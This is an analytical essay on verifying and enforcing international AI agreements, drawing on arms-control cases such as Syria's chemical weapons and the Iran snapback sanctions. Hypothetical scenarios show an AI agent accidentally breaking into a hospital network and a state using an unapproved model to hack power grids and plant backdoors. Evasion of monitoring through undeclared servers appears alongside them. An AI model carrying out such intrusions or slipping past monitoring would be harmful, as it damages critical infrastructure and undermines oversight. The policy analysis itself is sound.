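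A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. A state might admit that it was running an unlisted model but insist that the model was too weak to need approval. To check that claim, the other side would need access to the model or an agreed test of it. Negotiators could prepare for this by specifying in the agreement which test would settle the question and giving each side the right to demand it for as long as the restriction lasts.

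### Acting on ambiguous findings

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly forceful responses to inconclusive evidence. A verifying state can begin by asking for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission.

If the answer does not settle the matter, the inspecting state can start a focused investigation, using its existing methods more intensively on the suspicious site, company or group of employees. For instance, it might sample far more of one data centre's logs for a month. The extra sampling can help separate violations from false alarms. Such investigations are expensive for the inspected state too, which gives it a reason to keep careful records.

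The next option is to verify more intrusively than the agreement normally allows. With the inspected state's cooperation, tests could report more than a pass or fail. People could also read the declarations, starting with the inspected state's own employees. As a last resort, the verifying state's experts might read the code, though it would then no longer be confidential.

In extreme cases, the verifying state could demand a precautionary pause, in which the other side switches off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on declared chips but not on undeclared ones. Pausing 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume elsewhere. Government services that depend on the chips might also stop, so a state would have to trust its rival not to invent a suspicion during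 a crisis.

Finally, states can impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, to deter a state from committing a series of small violations, none of which can be proven. Suppose the violator gains 1 unit from each violation, and the evidence each time is 60 percent likely to be right. If other states act only on evidence they consider 90 percent reliable, the violator gains 10 units from ten violations and is never penalized. If they instead impose 60 percent of a 3-unit penalty each time, the violator loses 1.8 units per violation, which is more than it gains.

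Partial penalties are the most doubtful of the five. In this example, four out of ten would fall on an innocent state, and a government that punishes an innocent state may itself break the law. Focused investigations seem much safer, because an innocent state loses some time and privacy but can still clear its name.

### Proving a case with secret intelligence

A government often cannot reveal how it got its evidence. When the United States refused to name the 9M729 missile, it protected its sources but made Russia's professed confusion harder to refute. Describing the tests would have revealed to Russia which launches American sensors had seen. For AI, the source might be an informant in a ministry or access to an operator's network. Quoting one log entry could be enough for the inspected state to identify the source and cut it off.

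Allies may accept evidence that is shared with them privately. In November 2018 the Dutch government told its parliament that it could independently confirm Russia's violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and NATO's members jointly endorsed the American finding a week later. Other countries have less reason to trust evidence they cannot examine. In 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, a claim that came from an informant who had made it up.

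Intelligence is more useful when inspectors use it to decide where to look. Before North Korea's refusal, the United States had shown the IAEA's board satellite photographs of the two suspicious sites. But the agency's own samples had already shown that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong, so the case did not depend on American claims alone.

The parties to an AI agreement could use secret tips in the same way and also hide them. If an informant reported an unapproved model in one data centre, the verifying state could ask to inspect that building along with 19 others chosen at random. The inspected state would not know which building had prompted the request. This would require 20 inspections instead of one, and would work only if the verifying state often made requests of that size.

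### Questions through the US-China incident channel

Washington or Beijing could use the incident channel they announced in September 2026 to make a first request for clarification, but they announced it for incidents. A government that sends an alert about its own runaway agent chooses what to reveal, whereas one that is asked about a suspected violation has to account for its conduct, which neither government has promised to do.

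A channel also does not guarantee a reply. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for a day and a half because it had gone to the wrong mailbox. To be useful for clarification, the channel would need named technical staff on both sides, a deadline for replies, some protection for what each side disclosed, and a written rule that questions could refer to.

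Accidents seem the best place to start. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government. If the United States promptly identified the agent, explained its task and offered the logs, China could check this account against its own records. The United States would have to admit a failure, but it would have a strong interest in doing so before China discovered the intruder and drew its own conclusion.

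## Responding to a violation, and how verification helps

An apology and a set of logs might settle a dispute over an accidental intrusion. If the logs showed that a government had ordered the intrusion, the victim would have to decide how to respond. Supporters of verification argue that it makes this decision easier. Inspections produce evidence that other countries accept, so the victim need not act alone. Years of verified compliance make a breach stand out. If the parties have agreed on the consequences in advance, they do not have to bargain over them in a crisis. A government tempted to cheat can foresee this and so expects a response.

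The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that many scholars credit international institutions with supplying the information states need to return good and bad treatment in kind and to judge one another's reputations.

### Iklé's objection

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, questioned this optimism in a 1961 article, "After Detection – What?". A government may know about a violation and still do nothing. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, writes that Iklé expected the injured government to consider other policies more important than countering an evasion that had already succeeded. He had little faith in world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. A violator might also discourage the response, get around it or put up with it.

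Iklé compared possible reactions to a violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the research institute RAND. The injured country can try to restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. Restoring the situation does little to deter cheating, because a violator that is caught ends up no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter violations, a government has to convince others that it would respond by spending more on defence and risking a more dangerous arms race.

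In the earlier example, a 40 percent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating, but that assumed a penalty always followed. If other states penalise only half of detected violations, inspectors have to detect 80 percent of violations to deter the same state. If other states penalise fewer than 40 percent of detected violations, even perfect detection is not enough.

### Evidence, records and agreed consequences

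Iklé thought that evidence of a violation had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial. American evidence often did not meet this standard. Roberts mentions the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its allies were using a poison called "Yellow Rain", which failed to convince many friendly governments. Findings by international inspectors, or by equipment that both sides have tested, should be harder to dismiss. But Roberts suspects that some governments argue about the evidence because they find it more convenient than acting on it.

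Other states may accept the evidence of a violation and still not care. In the 1990s, Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Third countries matter for AI because they control much of the supply chain. The United States could not cut China off from advanced chips without the help of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them, and the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Both would lose sales by helping, and they might not accept that loss over a violation that did not threaten them, even if it was well documented.

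A clear rule seems to make a breach stand out. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, consider what would have happened if the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence. Without the 1972 treaty on such defences, the United States would have responded with a military or political move of its own. Building it in violation of the treaty would have provoked hostility in all areas and damaged cooperation for years.

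However, a violator can advance in small steps. The treaty required certain radars to be on the edge of the country. The Soviets put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. They then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier lack of reaction had encouraged them. Under an AI agreement, a state could likewise let an unlisted model handle a few requests in one ministry and see whether anyone objected. Verification would reveal the first step, but someone would still have to object to it.

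The history of trade disputes supports the claim about agreeing on consequences in advance. Under the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), an accused state could block a ruling against itself, and members authorised retaliation only once. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that the WTO reversed this by letting a winning state retaliate unless every member, including the winner, agrees to stop it. But in December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. A losing state could then stall a ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

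### Why states keep agreements

Iklé was concerned with states that cheat on purpose. Chayes and Chayes think such states are uncommon. They cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only forty interesting cases in which the government seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. States help write the agreements they sign, so the terms usually suit them. Officials then follow the rules out of routine, because reconsidering every commitment would take too much time.

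Chayes and Chayes argue that states usually fall short for reasons other than bad faith. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money and expertise to do what it promised, or it may need years to change how its companies and citizens behave. Sanctions don't address these causes, and they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Scholars of this school prefer clarifying the rules, giving technical help, making conduct more transparent and using persuasion.

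Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but dispute the explanation. They compare states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes even though the school has cut its rehearsals, perhaps because it has chosen easier music. States may comply without enforcement because they mostly sign agreements that require little of them. They measure the "depth" of an agreement by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by breaking it, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter violations.

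Some agreements may be too ambitious for any available punishment to sustain. In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to prevent cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat to end the deal forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

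Their most useful case for AI concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, to keep it from mixing with oil. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, and a port could detain or turn away a tanker without the right certificate. A single day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was easy to check, and the penalty was easy to impose. Limits on chips and approved models resemble the rule on tanks, while limits on what people do with a model resemble the old rule on discharges. However, a port can detain a visiting ship, and no government has comparable power over a rival's army.

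Downs and colleagues admit that some deep agreements, including the 1987 missile treaty, had no enforcement provisions. They suggest these agreements were less deep than they looked, because the Soviet system was changing and would soon have needed fewer weapons anyway.

Both schools' arguments apply to AI. The American and Chinese commitments of 2024 to 2026 are so vague that many disputes over them would be about what they mean, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. A government with few AI specialists may also be unable to check what its own agencies and companies are running, and software and training would help it more than a threat would. But good compliance with the 2023 declaration on military AI would be weak evidence that states would comply with a ban on AI-guided drones, because armed forces would have to give up far more under a ban.

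Verification can help a government identify the kind of violation it faces. If logs show that a technician loaded an outdated model and reported it the next day, it makes sense to offer help. Persuasion alone is unlikely to be enough if the same model ran for three months while a network tap was disconnected.

### From private protest to the Security Council

A private protest requires no legal justification and has few drawbacks. It gives the other state a chance to stop without embarrassment and shows that someone has noticed, a signal the United States did not send about the earlier Soviet radars. Making the violation public has no legal conditions either, but it can expose sources, and a government that has publicly denied a violation may find it harder to back down.

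The parties can also withdraw benefits that the agreement provides, such as shared safety research, a vote in its governing body or access to chips. The agreement should specify who may do this and on what evidence. The threat works only if the benefits are worth keeping. Threatening to withhold the best chips has little effect on a state that already cannot buy them, so an agreement that relaxed export controls in return for inspections would give both sides more to lose.

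A government can also stop selling chips or providing access to AI models on its own. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act a retorsion. It does not require a prior legal breach, so states could use it to respond to a violation of the Lima or Shenzhen understandings, which are not legally binding. Trade agreements may restrict it, although many contain exceptions for national security. Cutting off a cloud service takes effect the same day, while a ban on chip sales may take months to matter because the violator keeps the chips it has. The target can retaliate. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and restricted exports of them in 2025.

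Countermeasures go further. These are acts that would normally be unlawful but that international law permits in answer to another state's breach. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set several conditions:

- The other state must really have broken a legal obligation. A government that gets this wrong may itself be responsible for a breach.
- The injured state must first ask the other to comply, and must normally announce its plans and offer to negotiate. In urgent cases it may act at once to protect its rights.
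- The measures must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it, and must end when it complies.
- They must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

Suppose an AI treaty obliges two states to share data on security flaws, and one of them starts running unapproved models. The other could stop sharing the data until the violation ended, but it could not lawfully destroy a data centre in response. If it shut out the violator's inspectors, a tempting and reversible step, the violator would probably do the same, and both sides would lose the evidence from inspections.

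The rule on proportionality conflicts with deterrence. Downs and colleagues argue that a punishment only has to harm the violator as much as the violation benefited it, whether or not that seems fair. Under the law, however, the size of a countermeasure depends mainly on the injury to the victim. If a forbidden use brings a state 10 units of benefit and does 2 units of harm, a proportionate countermeasure may be too small to deter it. If the state might escape detection, the punishment needed to deter it is larger still. Negotiators can solve this problem by writing heavier consequences into the treaty, because a state that has consented to them in advance can't object that they are unlawful.

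A state can also suspend or end the treaty after a "material breach". Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this means rejecting the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Losing a log would not qualify, but secretly using an unapproved military model probably would. If the treaty is between two states, the injured one may then suspend all or part of it. It normally has to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. If the treaty has more parties, all the others must agree to suspend it for everyone, although a specially affected state can suspend it between itself and the violator. Suspension lets the injured state use the forbidden systems too, but Iklé thought this kind of restorative measure would do little to deter violations.

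Finally, the UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force if it finds a threat to peace. This takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, the countries with the most advanced AI, can each veto action against themselves.

### Chips that stop without a decision

Chips that shut down when they detect a violation, or when their licence expires, would remove the problem that worried Iklé, because no government would have to find the will to act. If both states had agreed to this mechanism by treaty, the shutdown would not need to meet the conditions for countermeasures either.

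But a machine would then act on evidence that may be wrong. In the earlier example, about two-thirds of alarms were false. A diplomat can respond to a false alarm by asking a question, but an automatic system might shut down a hospital's computers. This risk, like the risk of abuse mentioned earlier, is a reason to require several parties to approve any enforcement action, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

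Suppose five key holders examine each case, three must approve a shutdown, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each wrongly approves a shutdown in 10 percent of false alarms, the group does so in less than 1 percent. If each correctly approves a shutdown in 80 percent of real violations, the group does so in about 94 percent. On these assumptions, the group makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than any single member. The advantage shrinks if the key holders rely on the same faulty report, and it disappears if three of them always vote with one ally.

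Requiring approval also brings back the delay and bargaining that automatic enforcement was supposed to avoid. As a compromise, machines under suspicion could stop accepting new work for 24 hours and then resume unless the key holders extended the pause. This would limit the damage from a false alarm and force a quick decision. It would not affect undeclared chips that lacked the mechanism.

### Syria's chemical weapons

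Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then had to check Syria's declaration. Part of this worked well. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed, as were all the declared chemicals that Syria shipped abroad in 2014.

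But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors raised 26 issues, many about large quantities of possibly undeclared weapons, and had resolved only seven of them by April 2026. By July 2020, investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. That month, the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind the attacks, and to resolve the open issues, but Syria did none of this.

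In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. They had never done this to a state before, according to Newsday (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reports that 87 countries voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. The finding had persuaded a large majority, but Russia, China and Iran voted against the suspension.

Losing a vote in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW* quotes the new Syrian government's envoy as saying that the previous government kept using chemical weapons until December 2024, the month it fell. Stronger responses did not depend on the inspectors' findings. In 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons. That April, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days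 after another nerve gas attack, months before international investigators named anyone responsible.

The new government gave the inspectors much more access. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved. By April 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 places and received over 50,000 pages of documents. In May it announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

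Members restored Syria's rights in July 2026. The original decision required Syria to meet all three demands from 2020 first, and as of April it had met none. But the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had already allowed the council to consider progress instead, and stated that this set no precedent. This flexibility rewarded a cooperative government, although a future violator may hope for the same leniency.

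Verification led to the destruction of the declared weapons, supplied the evidence for the suspension, and left inspectors a list of unanswered questions that they could take up when the government changed. It could not reveal most of what Syria had hidden or stop the attacks. The outcome fits Roberts's 2001 observation that states had rarely brought a serious violator back into compliance except after a change of regime.

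### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a much stronger response to violations. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the IAEA, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. To prevent a veto from protecting Iran later, the negotiators invented a procedure called "snapback". Any participant could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains that the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

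The United States was the first country to abandon its commitments under the Iran nuclear deal. It withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, says the withdrawal undermined the benefits of sanctions relief and prompted Iran's increasingly open breaches. Verification had made clear who was keeping the deal, but it did not protect Iran from renewed American sanctions.

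IAEA reports also made Iran's breaches clear from 2019. France's representative cited them as evidence that Iran had exceeded all the limits, according to the record of the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. Yet France, Germany and Britain waited until 28 August 2025 to trigger snapback, less than two months before the option expired. They had tried to negotiate first, and in July they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The procedure then worked as planned. Only four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, and the sanctions returned a month after the notification. They include an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, and asset freezes (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms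 Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*).

The automatic procedure had shortened the last step to 30 days, but governments took six years to decide to use it. By then Iran had enriched 440.9 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent, close to the level for weapons, and had gained experience with advanced centrifuges that sanctions could not take away. The IAEA's board had also found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, Israel had attacked the next day, and the United States had struck nuclear sites later that month.

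Formally restoring the sanctions did not ensure that states would apply them. Iran argued that the European notification was invalid (Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025)), and Russia and China also rejected it. The Council never approved the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it (Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)). As at the WTO, states that could not veto the penalty blocked the appointments needed to carry it out.

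Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's uranium stock since the strikes of June 2025, and Iran says war has made inspections impossible, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026). On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. The next day, China and Russia again refused to recognise the committee that oversees the sanctions, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

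The two penalties were very different, but neither government had much left to lose when it was penalized. Syria was already isolated and at war, and the heaviest American sanctions on Iran had been back in force since 2018. This suggests that negotiators of an AI agreement should work as hard to keep the benefits of compliance valuable as to make violators lose them automatically.

### One violation, with and without verification

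Suppose two states, A and B, have a treaty that allows only approved models in their declared data centres. B secretly loads an unapproved model onto some of its declared chips and uses it to hack A's power companies. The model enters two companies a day, copies the plans of their networks and leaves a hidden way back in. B wants to break into 120 companies in 60 days. The dates below are illustrative.

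| Day | With verification and agreed consequences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Network taps show traffic that matches no logged exchange. A tells its power companies to look for intruders | Nobody in A notices anything |
| 3 | A asks B for an explanation, which the treaty requires within three days | |
| 6 | B blames a faulty tap | |
| 10 | Engineers from both states find that the tap works. B refuses to let them re-run the work on those chips | |
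| 13 | A declares a violation and cuts B's companies off from its cloud services, as the treaty allows | The model has entered about 26 companies |
| 60 | | The model has entered all 120 |
| 100 | | A company finds an intruder |
| 160 | | A's intelligence agency links the attack to B, using a source it cannot reveal |
| 200 | | A accuses B, which denies everything |
| 300 | | Some of A's allies agree to restrict chip sales to B |

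With verification, A's companies start looking for the hidden ways into their networks on day 2 and can close any they find, so B never gets access to most of the grid. But A cannot undo the copying of plans, and even with verification B may have those of up to 26 companies by the time A imposes the penalty. Without verification, B has all the plans and could have used its access to the networks for months before anyone responded.

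Waiting three hundred days is not especially pessimistic. Services Australia apparently went 83 days without noticing the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

Under the treaty, A only has to show that B ran work it had not logged and then refused a check, either of which is a violation. A does not have to prove who attacked the power companies, which might take months. A can also begin with a measure that harms nobody if the alarm is false. On day 2, it can tell companies to look for intruders, which takes some staff time but does not require accusing anyone. The penalty that might hurt an innocent state comes only after B has had a chance to explain.

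Iklé's objection still applies on day 13. A might be negotiating a trade deal with B, or its technology companies might object to losing B's business. The treaty would make inaction more embarrassing, but it could not make A cut off the cloud services. B might also decide that the plans were worth the penalty.

Some attacks would be too fast for these measures to stop. If the model could black out a city within an hour of starting, the alarm on day 2 would come too late, and verification would help mainly to establish who was responsible and to deter the next attack. If B ran an open-weight model on one undeclared server, there would be no tap to trigger an alarm. Unless an informant came forward, events would follow the right-hand column of the table, whether or not there was a treaty.
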